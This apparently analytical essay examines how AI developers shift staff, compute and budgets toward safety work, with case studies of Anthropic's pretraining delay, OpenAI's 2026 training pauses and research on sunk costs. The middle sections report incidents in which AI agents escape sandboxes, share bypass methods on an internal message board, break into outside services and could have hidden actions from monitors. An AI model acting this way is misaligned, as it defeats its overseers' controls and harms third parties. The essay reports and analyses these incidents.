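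Part of the demand is for security work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and it is replacing outside software with its own. Good engineers can learn this important work fairly quickly, but it adds little to anyone's understanding of why a model deceives people. A count of staff moved "to safety" covers both security work and research on problems like deception, just as a percentage of compute for safety can cover both monitoring and research.

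The team leaders may matter more than the same number of other researchers. Researchers watch where respected colleagues go, and a senior engineer who moves brings a reputation and a habit of getting things done inside the company, both of which the old team loses. That loss would be a serious setback for a developer trying to build its next model as fast as possible, but Anthropic had just decided to go slower.

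Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, which also made these people unusually easy to move, because some of the staff who would have run it had less urgent work to do. Keeping them on the new problems will be harder once the run starts and the pretraining team wants them back.

A short assignment can waste most of the effort spent on learning. Suppose an engineer produces work worth 10 units a month on pretraining. If she moves to safety, she starts at 5 units a month, improves steadily to 15 by the end of the sixth month, and stays there.

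| Time on safety work | Value produced | Value if she had stayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22.5 | 30 | −7.5 |
| 6 months | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 months | 150 | 120 | +30 |

If Anthropic moves a reassigned researcher back after three months, it loses 7.5 units and she has learned a job she no longer does. If she stays for a year, it gains 30 units. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any job that people get better at, which is a reason to decide at the start how long a reassignment will last.

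The essay came two weeks after Anthropic went public, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Anthropic went ahead with the move despite having new shareholders to satisfy and the difficulty of retraining. This is strong evidence that a large developer can shift a hundred engineers when its chief executive wants to, although it may well be unable to shift a thousand without stopping something that customers depend on.

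### A safety team changes its own course

Safety researchers can keep working in a specialism after it has stopped being useful. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain fully how the neural networks inside AI models turn an input into an answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team was moving to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

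A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but the team was making progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for working models on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

Several of the forces that Sydow and colleagues describe could have kept the team working toward full explanation. Its members had built software and careers around that goal, and other laboratories had followed them. They changed direction anyway, so they weren't locked in. The change was easier because the new work is close to the old. The same people still study the insides of the same models, and the new tools depend on what they had learned about reading internal activity.

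They were also not alone, since Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had set out a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A researcher who gives up an approach alone risks looking like someone who failed at it. But when the leading teams all give it up, a reputation built on that approach loses its value, so researchers have less to lose by leaving.

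An outsider can't tell whether the team made the change at the right time. It may have waited a year too long, or it may have needed those years to learn that the tools would work. The new horizon also carries a risk. A team looking for results in 18 months will leave alone a problem that needs five years of work, and few people outside the developers can study their models' internals as closely as the team can.

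### Buying researchers instead of moving them

Meta brought in most of the expertise it wanted from outside the company. After a disappointing release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it invested $14.3bn in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Apple and other companies. A few of their pay packages reportedly exceeded $100m over several years.

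In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in the same division. The cuts affected its older research laboratory, FAIR, and product and infrastructure teams, but not the small group where most of the expensive recruits worked. Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR and doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence, announced the following month that he was leaving to start a company.

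Meta hired and fired AI staff within a few months of each other, so it can't have been short of researchers in general. Its managers evidently thought that people who had already built the best models elsewhere were worth far more than its existing staff, even if those staff had time to learn. The managers may have been right about the skills, but they may also have wanted to change how the old teams worked. Baron and colleagues associate that kind of change with long-serving staff leaving, and Meta intended some of the departures.

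Using US census data, Kim (2020) found that people who joined a company because it had bought their start-up left at higher rates than ordinary recruits. Kim attributes this to their having had no say in the move. Companies that made many such purchases got better at keeping people. Meta's star recruits chose to join, so the finding applies less well to them than to an engineer whose manager moves her to safety work without asking her. It suggests asking for volunteers, at least at first.

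Another drawback of outside hiring is that it can move safety researchers between developers without adding to their number. When Andrea Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, for example, the two companies together had no more safety researchers than before. If every developer filled its safety teams from the others, wages would go up and the amount of safety research would hardly change. When a developer moves its own capability engineers to safety work, the total amount of safety research rises, and more people will know how to do the work next time.

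### How far the evidence on scientists applies to engineers

Changing research problems should be easier for employees at an AI developer than for NIH-funded scientists. A professor who changes subject leaves behind a laboratory built for the old one, while an engineer keeps the same computers, the same models and most of the same code. She can also move with her team, and she doesn't need citations from researchers she doesn't know.

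An AI developer can tell its researchers what to work on, whereas Myers studied people who were free to turn down money to change topics. But a good AI researcher can get another job within days, so managers also have to negotiate. Myers's results suggest that using money to persuade someone who would rather work on something else is expensive.

AI tools may be making researchers' skills less specific to one field. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular domain. If AI agents can write the code and explain unfamiliar tools, a newcomer to a field spends less time on the parts that used to take months.

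This evidence is limited, because Wilmers and colleagues work for Anthropic and what managers look for in recruits only indirectly shows how well existing staff do after a move. Judgement may also be the part of expertise that transfers least. A capability engineer can usually tell whether a change worked by checking whether the model's score went up. In safety research, a model that passes a test for deception may be honest, or may have recognised the test. Researchers need experience with that kind of failure to know which results to distrust, and AI agents can help them write tests faster without giving them that experience.

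How far the new problem is from a person's previous work probably matters more than whether they are a scientist or an engineer. People who move from inference to monitoring, or from pretraining to filtering dangerous material out of pretraining data, should lose a few weeks of work. Moving them to the problem of verifying the aims of a system smarter than they are is closer to the moves that Hill and colleagues found to carry a large penalty, although there are few specialists in that subject and they are not obviously close to an answer themselves.

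A developer can assign new recruits to different problems without moving existing staff, just as it can assign new chips to different work as its compute grows. People early in their careers have the least to unlearn and can go straight into safety. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior posts make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring. A developer that hires mainly experienced people gets more done sooner, but it also takes on habits they formed elsewhere.

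### Leaving to found a new developer

Researchers who can't change their employer's course sometimes start again elsewhere. Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, left with several colleagues at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that people who have their own vision should carry it out with colleagues they trust.

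Founding a new organization avoids most of these obstacles. The founders choose their own employment model and have no older projects to fund. They also avoid the pivot penalty, because they keep working on the subject they know and change only who decides its purpose. Amodei's group brought years of experience in training large language models, which was the tacit knowledge that mattered most.

The researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had to do without OpenAI's chips, code and customers, and newcomers now need far more of all three. Anthropic raised $124m in its first large funding round in 2021, less than a tenth of what it later agreed to pay SpaceX for a single month. Investors will still back famous researchers. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, weeks after leaving OpenAI, and the company said it would build nothing else until it had a safe superintelligence.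 It raised $1bn within three months. That money makes it less dependent on customers, but won't pay for enough compute to keep up with the largest developers for long.

Departures also weaken the case for a different course inside the company, because the people who leave are often those who argued hardest for it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how an organisation loses the people most likely to make it improve when its most demanding members can easily leave. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team's requests for compute were reportedly less successful once Sutskever was no longer there to make them.

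A new developer soon takes on commitments that limit its choices. A founding team that wants to work at the frontier has to buy compute, which takes investors and customers. Within five years of its founding, Anthropic had signed contracts that commit it into the 2030s. It had also become one of the competitors that OpenAI's managers worry about, and Claude's lead in writing code was part of the background to OpenAI's code red.

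## Training systems built before safety requirements

An engineer who moves from capability research to safety work still has to use her company's existing training system. Different teams built its parts over several years, mostly to make training faster. A new safety requirement, such as a rule that no model may reach the internet during training, has to work with every part of the system. How long that takes depends largely on how those parts are connected.

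### From data to release

Building a model starts with data. One team collects text, removes duplicates and junk, and may filter out dangerous material such as instructions for making pathogens. It also chooses a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into the fragments the model reads. These decisions constrain every later stage. Engineers can't normally replace the tokenizer without repeating much of the pretraining, and filtering the data afterwards won't remove what the model has already learned.

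The tools for measuring progress also depend on the data team. OpenAI recently published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict unseen text. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that different tokenizers give different scores, and that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Part of the apparent difference between those models could therefore come from the tokenizer.

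Pretraining turns the data into a base model. It occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, so the data team has to finish by the time those chips are free. The reinforcement learning team then trains the base model on tasks such as fixing software. It needs a supply of tasks, programs that score the attempts, and isolated machines where the model can run code. The team can build most of this during pretraining by testing it on the previous model. But if the new model is much more capable, the tasks may be too easy and the isolation too weak.

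Testers come next, and their tests have to suit whatever the reinforcement learning team has produced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on tasks for long periods. When some staff began using it, it failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The old tests may have been good enough for models that worked for shorter periods.

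Release is the easiest stage to postpone because no other stage depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But a developer that finds a problem this late has already paid for the training and may have to repeat some of it. Fixing a fault in the pretraining data could take months.

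### Parts and links

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained in *Architectural Innovation* (1990) why successful companies often fail at changes that look minor. They separated knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts fit together, which they called architectural knowledge. In one of their examples, a company that makes ceiling fans is changing a part when it improves the motor. If it starts making portable fans, it still needs blades, a motor and a control, but it has to work out again how they fit together.

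A company usually learns early on how the parts of a system fit together and then stops thinking about it. It organises its teams around the parts, and each team learns whom to talk to and what it can ignore. These habits save time as long as the parts keep fitting together in the same way. When that changes, people tend to look for the problem inside a part, because that is where their experience is.

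Henderson and Clark tested this on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that transfer circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. A different company took the lead in each new generation, although the established firms had invested in the new machines too. Kasper Instruments, for example, made aligners that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. The next type left a tiny gap between the mask and the wafer, and the mechanism that set the gap had to be far more accurate, but Kasper adapted its old design. When customers complained about the results, its engineers blamed the customers' processing, and later dismissed Canon's much more successful machine as a copy of theirs.

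This evidence comes from one hardware industry, and engineers can change software much faster than optical machinery. But AI developers seem just as likely to repair a component and overlook how it connects to the others.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. While the company was testing its agents' hacking skills, some agents found ways to reach the internet. They shared these methods on a message board improvised inside Artifactory, a service that stores software packages for many jobs. By 4 July the agents' activity had caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, blocked one route to extra privileges, and removed exposed passwords and keys. It later rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board, and then resumed the cybersecurity tests. In mid-July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an intrusion that OpenAI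 later traced to its own agents.

Engineers had connected many jobs to one service, Artifactory, so that the jobs could share software, and the same connection let agents share ways around the controls. The repairs to Artifactory were sensible, and this problem is much easier to see now than it was for whoever had to get a crashed server working again.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had broken into Hugging Face and four other services. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly. Its engineers then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls,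 while others needed changes first.

OpenAI described several new requirements on 18 August, including stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model. The company redesigned its network controls so that an attacker who takes over one job cannot use it to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. Nearly all of these changes affect connections between systems. A team can improve a grading program without telling anyone else, but a rule about network connections applies to every connected job, so the engineers had to check each one.

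OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while staff used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and test the safeguards. Forlini reported that other research and work on customer products continued. According to The Next Web, Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Models that had already finished reinforcement learning could proceed to testing and release.

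The break-in was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the "critical" level of cyberattack ability, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had. This commitment seems to have influenced the company more than its pledge of 20% of compute. It specified an event and a response, so staff could tell when it applied, although OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level. The company is now rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

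On 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to stricter environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. Otherwise, the new rules could have delayed the people studying Astra's behaviour as long as everyone else, because restrictions on a model apply to anyone who runs it.

### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had taken substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. The only dollar estimate comes from experts who told Fortune that the compute for investigating the hack probably cost between $4m and $15m. OpenAI planned to spend about $45bn on servers in 2026, or roughly $15m every three hours.

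The investigation was presumably a small part of the total cost. Other models used much of the compute that Astra lost, so most of the chips did not stand idle. The remaining costs were engineers' time and delay. If a new model would bring in an extra $300m a month, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $140m, more than nine times the highest estimate for the investigation.

Monitoring is a continuing cost, and OpenAI previously concentrated it on the work it considered riskiest. The overhead is roughly 20% on monitored inference, though the company says this varies substantially between jobs. A spokesperson said OpenAI will not charge customers for it because it is a cost of internal research.

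How much monitoring slows a training run depends on how much of the run is inference. Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 100 units of compute, 70 for the model's attempts at its tasks and 30 for updating the model. Monitoring the attempts adds 14 units. If the developer has no spare chips, a 50-day run now takes 57 days. If the attempts used only 30 of the 100 units, monitoring would add 6 and the run would take 53 days.

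A developer that carried out five of the 57-day runs one after another would lose 35 days, two and a half times as long as OpenAI's pause. It could avoid the delay by buying more chips or taking them from other work. OpenAI may have used some of the 5 to 10% of compute it moved to safety to avoid this kind of delay.

### When the held work resumed

By 26 August OpenAI had restarted some smaller training runs and tests but not its largest planned run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models after an internal research model exploited a configuration mistake on 2 September to gain limited internet access, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

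OpenAI used this second pause to test its own defences. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, so the second pause lasted about four weeks at most. It also barred all internet access during the training of its most advanced models.

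A complete ban is crude, but it is easier to check than hundreds of separate permissions, any of which someone can set wrongly. It also makes some training harder. For example, an agent learning to research questions online now needs an offline copy of the web pages, which somebody has to build.

The September escape shows that the August changes were incomplete. Two outside safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

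It is unclear whether the work that resumed on 1 October included the large run that OpenAI put on hold in the summer. If so, the run had been on hold for at least 44 days, counting from the company's announcement of the hold.

### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

Anthropic slowed down at an earlier stage of production, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced the staff moves and a delay to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, which will last at least six weeks, until January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't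 satisfied by January, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI.

In August, days before OpenAI described its slowdown, Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, and pointed to a 186-page risk report. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, it mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted. Anthropic therefore decided to slow down within about ten weeks of defending its safeguards.

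During the delay, Anthropic has been changing the system that will train the model. Mathur reported that it has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It also now assesses whether a significant new algorithm is safe and easy to monitor before adding it to training. For example, an algorithm could make a model faster by letting it reason in internal numbers instead of written text, but monitors that read the written reasoning would then stop working. A developer that notices this before pretraining can choose another algorithm, rather than having to build new monitors or train another model afterwards.

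The delay was less disruptive for Anthropic because the run had not begun. Its engineers had no half-trained model to set aside, and the company could use the chips for other work. Sales and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although this is weak evidence of their views because funds that follow MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic might have had less to fear from its new shareholders than the warning in its prospectus suggested.

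A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on the later stages anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to Anthropic, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That is a good reason to believe in the delay, but we don't know how much other work depended on the original date, and so how much the company gave up.

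### Six weeks or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even so, the postponement is roughly 95% shorter than the six weeks. The main reason he gives is that Anthropic delayed a pretraining run without stopping the rest of its research and development.

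An invented example may help show how so much of a delay can be recovered. Suppose the pretraining run would have taken 90 days, and during the six-week wait researchers find improvements that reduce the compute it needs by 15%. The run now takes 76.5 days, so it starts 42 days late but finishes only 28.5 days late. Meanwhile, other teams have kept improving existing models, and those models help with the research. If the dangerous capabilities would only have appeared two or three models later, there is time to recover most of the remaining 28.5 days.

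Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to make up for lost pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to spend the time looking for better training methods. Both could happen during Anthropic's own delay.

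Pretraining probably matters more now than it did two years ago. thezvi concluded from OpenAI's figures that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A six-week delay would have set OpenAI back very little in 2024 and would set it back more today. Even so, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a temporary ban on training models with a lower pretraining loss to be good but less good than other ways of slowing AI development.

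Forecasters can estimate a difference of two to three days by running the same model with and without the delay, because many of the errors should cancel out when they compare the results. They can't predict the date itself to within a week. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, but one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at only 50%. The comparison still depends on the model's assumption about how much other research has to wait for a new base model, which outsiders can't observe.

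Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because they measured different things. A delay can use up much of a company's lead over its competitors and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's stated aim was to make its next model safer and harder to steal, and neither the six weeks nor the three days measures that. If its only aim had been postponement, it would have given up a lot for very little. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that a slowdown should last long enough for a developer to meet a safety standard. By that test, the delay should be judged by what Anthropic has fixed when pretraining starts.

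### Requirements built in beforehand

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed large parts of their training systems within weeks or a few months, so neither was locked in to the systems it had built. The amount of work this took probably depended on how much of the new requirement the existing system already met.

Suppose a developer has 400 types of job that each connect to the internet in a different way, and an engineer needs three days to review and change each one. Banning internet access would take 1,200 days of work, or four working weeks for 60 engineers. Another developer has the same 400 jobs, but years ago it made nearly all of them use one standard connection. One team can change that connection in 10 days of work, and engineers then spend three days on each of the 40 jobs that don't use it, for a total of 130 days. Even if the standard connection took 300 days to build, this developer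 does far less work overall, although those 300 days may have looked like a waste until the ban.

The gap widens as the first developer adds jobs that rely on its old connections, so this is closer to path dependence than to inertia.

AI may be reducing the labour such repairs require. OpenAI's agents found holes in its defences within weeks, and Claude is helping Anthropic write secure replacements for outside software. Work that would once have taken a large engineering team a year might soon take a small team a month. Retrofitting would then be less of an obstacle, though somebody would still have to check what the agents had written.

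The two cases are an imperfect comparison between building safety in from the start and adding it later. OpenAI was responding to an emergency, while Anthropic could choose when to act. Anthropic also hadn't built everything in beforehand, since it still had to fix thousands of security flaws and build its restricted clusters.

The limited evidence on cost comes almost entirely from the companies. A developer can appear serious about safety by saying a pause was very expensive, or reassure investors by saying it was cheap. There is little to check such statements against apart from the estimate for the hack investigation and OpenAI's partial figures on GPUs and monitoring. Evaluators who already work inside these companies could help by collecting data on how many days of engineering each change took and how long each job waited.

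The changes that became public are also the ones the companies decided were feasible. If managers at either company considered a stricter requirement but dropped it because it would have meant spending a year rebuilding the training system, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

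## Sunk costs, budget habits and evidence from large companies

A developer that could afford to change its training system or drop a research direction may still carry on as before, because its managers don't want to write off money they have spent or because they set this year's budget by adjusting last year's. Neither habit makes it more expensive to change course. Psychologists and economists have studied both, mostly in students and in large companies with several businesses.

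### Paying more and staying longer

A sunk cost is no reason to continue with a plan. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people follow this rule. They asked 61 students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, and that they expected to enjoy Wisconsin more. In the scenario, both trips were on the same weekend, and the students could not sell or return either ticket. Thirty-three chose the more expensive Michigan trip, even though they expected to enjoy it less.

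Arkes and Blumer's field study used real money. In 1982 the ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at one of three prices, assigned in random order. The researchers left out six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets the others used.

| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
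|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (full price) | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once they had their tickets, all three groups could see the same plays at no further cost. But in the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than the others. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Arkes and Blumer used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the direction they had predicted. Counting differences in either direction, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 7 or 8% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. The people who paid $8 also went about as often as those who paid $13, although they would have wasted less money by staying home.

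The most dramatic result came from a question that asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10m into developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, a competitor started selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the money. Another 60 students read that the company had spent nothing and that an employee was proposing to develop such a plane with $1m. Only 10 (17%) agreed.

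The second group might have refused because a plane developed for $1m would probably be bad. Arkes and Blumer therefore asked a third group about spending $10m on a new project, and again 10 out of 60 agreed. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first group could get a $10m plane for another $1m, while the second would have got a $1m plane for $1m and the third a $10m plane for $10m. Finishing was the best bargain of the three even for someone who ignored past spending, so some of the 85% may have been reasoning correctly. Arkes and Blumer accept that their more complicated stories leave room for other explanations.

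Past spending also seems to make people more optimistic. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested gave an average of 41%, compared with 34% for those who had not. A manager with this bias would honestly report that a failing project still has good prospects. Training may not help much, since students who had taken economics courses showed the effect as strongly as those who had not.

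### Why a loss invites another

Arkes and Blumer think people carry on mainly because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. They also use the economist Richard Thaler's explanation, which draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses. In that theory, each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

Suppose losing $*x* hurts by √*x* units. Two friends have tickets to a football game during a blizzard. Getting there is as unpleasant as losing $9, so it hurts by 3 units, and watching the game is worth 3 units. One friend got his ticket free, so he doesn't care whether he goes. The other paid $16. If he stays at home, he feels the $16 loss, which hurts by 4 units. If he goes, he feels a total loss of $25, which hurts by 5 units, but he gains 3 from the game and ends up 2 units down. He therefore prefers to go,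 although the blizzard and the game are the same for both friends.

A manager whose project has already lost $400m might see another $20m as a small addition to a loss she already has to explain.

### Responsibility for a failure

A manager may also persist with a failing project because she feels responsible for it. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play managers making an investment. He varied whether they were responsible for the company's first investment and whether they learned that it had gone well or badly. They then decided how much more to invest. Arkes and Blumer report that students who felt responsible for a failed decision invested more in it than students whose decision had succeeded.

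Staw varied responsibility and results, but not how much the company had already spent, so his study is about escalating commitment, which means putting more into a course of action because it is failing. Sunk cost is one possible reason for doing this. Another is that someone who chose the project may want to prove that the choice was right. *Escalation of Commitment in Individual and Group Decision Making* (Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman, 1984) cites earlier research which found that managers put more into a disappointing investment if they had chosen it themselves than if a colleague had.

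FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two later attempts to repeat Staw's result, and neither fully reproduced it. In 2021, Białek and colleagues found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results in 2022.

Researchers also disagree about who is most at risk. The reference entry *Sunk cost fallacy* cites a 2021 study which found that people better at cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a first intuition, were less prone to sunk-cost behaviour. Białek and colleagues found no such link with escalation. Clever executives may not be immune, and executives who back a struggling project are not necessarily trying to justify themselves.

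### When carrying on is sensible

A project that looks like a bad investment as a whole may still be worth funding for one more stage. Suppose a research project costs $40m to finish and has a 30% chance of returning $100m, and otherwise returns nothing. A developer that had to commit all the money now would expect to lose $10m. But if the first $10m pays for an experiment that shows whether the method works, the developer can spend the other $30m only after a good result. It then pays $10m for certain and has a 30% chance of gaining $70m, for an expected net gain of $11m.

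Stopping today would destroy that option if the team broke up and nobody else understood its code. The team would also lose the chance to learn more, because it's often impossible to tell from a half-finished experiment whether the idea was bad or only the first attempt at it. To tell this kind of persistence from escalation, it helps to know whether the managers said beforehand which result would make them stop, and whether they stopped when they got it.

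Reputation is another reason to continue a struggling project. If a company cancels projects at the first setback, its best people may propose only safe ones, so some stubbornness can help the company. But a manager may also continue a project because cancelling it would damage her own career, which is rational for her but bad for the company.

Moving money to wherever it earns most can have a similar drawback. In Brusco and Panunzi's model, from *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, managers value the funds they control. If headquarters takes the money a division earns and gives it to a more promising one, the first division's manager has less reason to earn it. A company could therefore do better by promising to leave some money where it is, even though headquarters would regret the promise whenever a better use came up.

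### How a budget repeats itself

Most companies give the same business units the same resources year after year, according to *How to put your money where your strategy is* (Hall, Lovallo and Musters, 2012). They wrote it for McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on this problem, but there are good reasons to think the problem is real.

Starting from last year's budget and arguing about changes is much quicker than reviewing every project. If the head of research at OpenAI spent two hours on each of his 300 or so projects, one full review would take him 15 working weeks. But if every team gets the same percentage increase, each team's share stays the same. If a safety team has 6 of 100 units of compute and everything doubles over a year, it ends up with 12 of 200, which is still 6%.

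Managers also resist losing resources. Rita McGrath, who writes about business strategy, points out that most managers owe their powerful positions to running a large, successful business, so shrinking it or giving its assets to another business is against their interests. They also know more about their own unit than headquarters does, so they can usually find a respectable argument for keeping its budget.

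The third habit is to split money too evenly. Economists had noticed that companies with several businesses tend to subsidise weak divisions with money from strong ones, and had blamed conflicts between headquarters and the divisions. Bardolet, Fox and Lovallo (2011), in *Corporate Capital Allocation*, argue that the subsidies reflect a more general tendency to allocate money evenly. Bardolet, Lovallo and Rumelt (2010), in *The hand of corporate management in capital allocations*, found no evidence that the subsidies made weak businesses profitable more often.

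An even split depends on how a company divides its staff into teams. Suppose executives think safety research deserves 6% of compute but settle halfway between that and an equal share for each team. If the teams are pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety, an equal share is 33% and safety gets about 20%. If the company divides its capability researchers into five teams instead of two, an equal share is 17% and safety gets about 11%, even though the executives still think it deserves 6%.

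The bias toward splitting budgets evenly would help a small safety team if the team has its own budget line. Merging the team into a larger research department could remove that advantage, though merging might have other benefits. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its research compute, so this bias probably has little influence there, unless the company divides its compute among a great many teams.

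Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes found something similar when they surveyed finance chiefs for *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*. Even companies that actively move capital between divisions tend to spread it relatively evenly, and large parts of the budget never reach top management for approval. In *Capital Allocation and Delegation of Decision-Making Authority within Firms*, Graham, Harvey and Puri (2011) found that most companies use net present value (today's value of a project's expected future cash) but also rely on the reputation of the division's manager and on senior managers' "gut feel". A safety team has little cash flow to show, so it would depend more than other teams on its leader's reputation. The Superalignment team's experience after it lost Ilya Sutskever fits this.

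Companies change their budget habits under enough pressure. Matvos and Seru (2011), in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that American conglomerates shifted resources between industries when shocks to the financial sector made outside money harder to get.

### Companies that move more money

Companies that reallocate more capital among their business units tend to be more profitable. Lovallo, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Resource re-allocation capabilities in internal capital markets*, followed several thousand American-listed firms over 18 years. They measured how much each firm's allocation changed from year to year and compared this with two measures of the firm's overall financial performance. Performance rose with reallocation up to a point and then fell, but nearly all the firms were on the rising part of the curve.

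One simple measure of such a change is the sum of the shares that units lost. By this measure, Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that Anthropic reallocated 17% of its compute spending in a year, since only the share for paying customers fell. But spending didn't fall in dollars in any category, so a high score doesn't mean that any unit had to cut its spending.

The correlation might not mean that reallocation raises profits. A profitable company has more money to put into new businesses, so the profits could come first. Or one unit's market may boom, which raises the company's profits and attracts capital to that unit in the same year. Good managers might also reallocate well and run their businesses well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a case where some companies reallocated more for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

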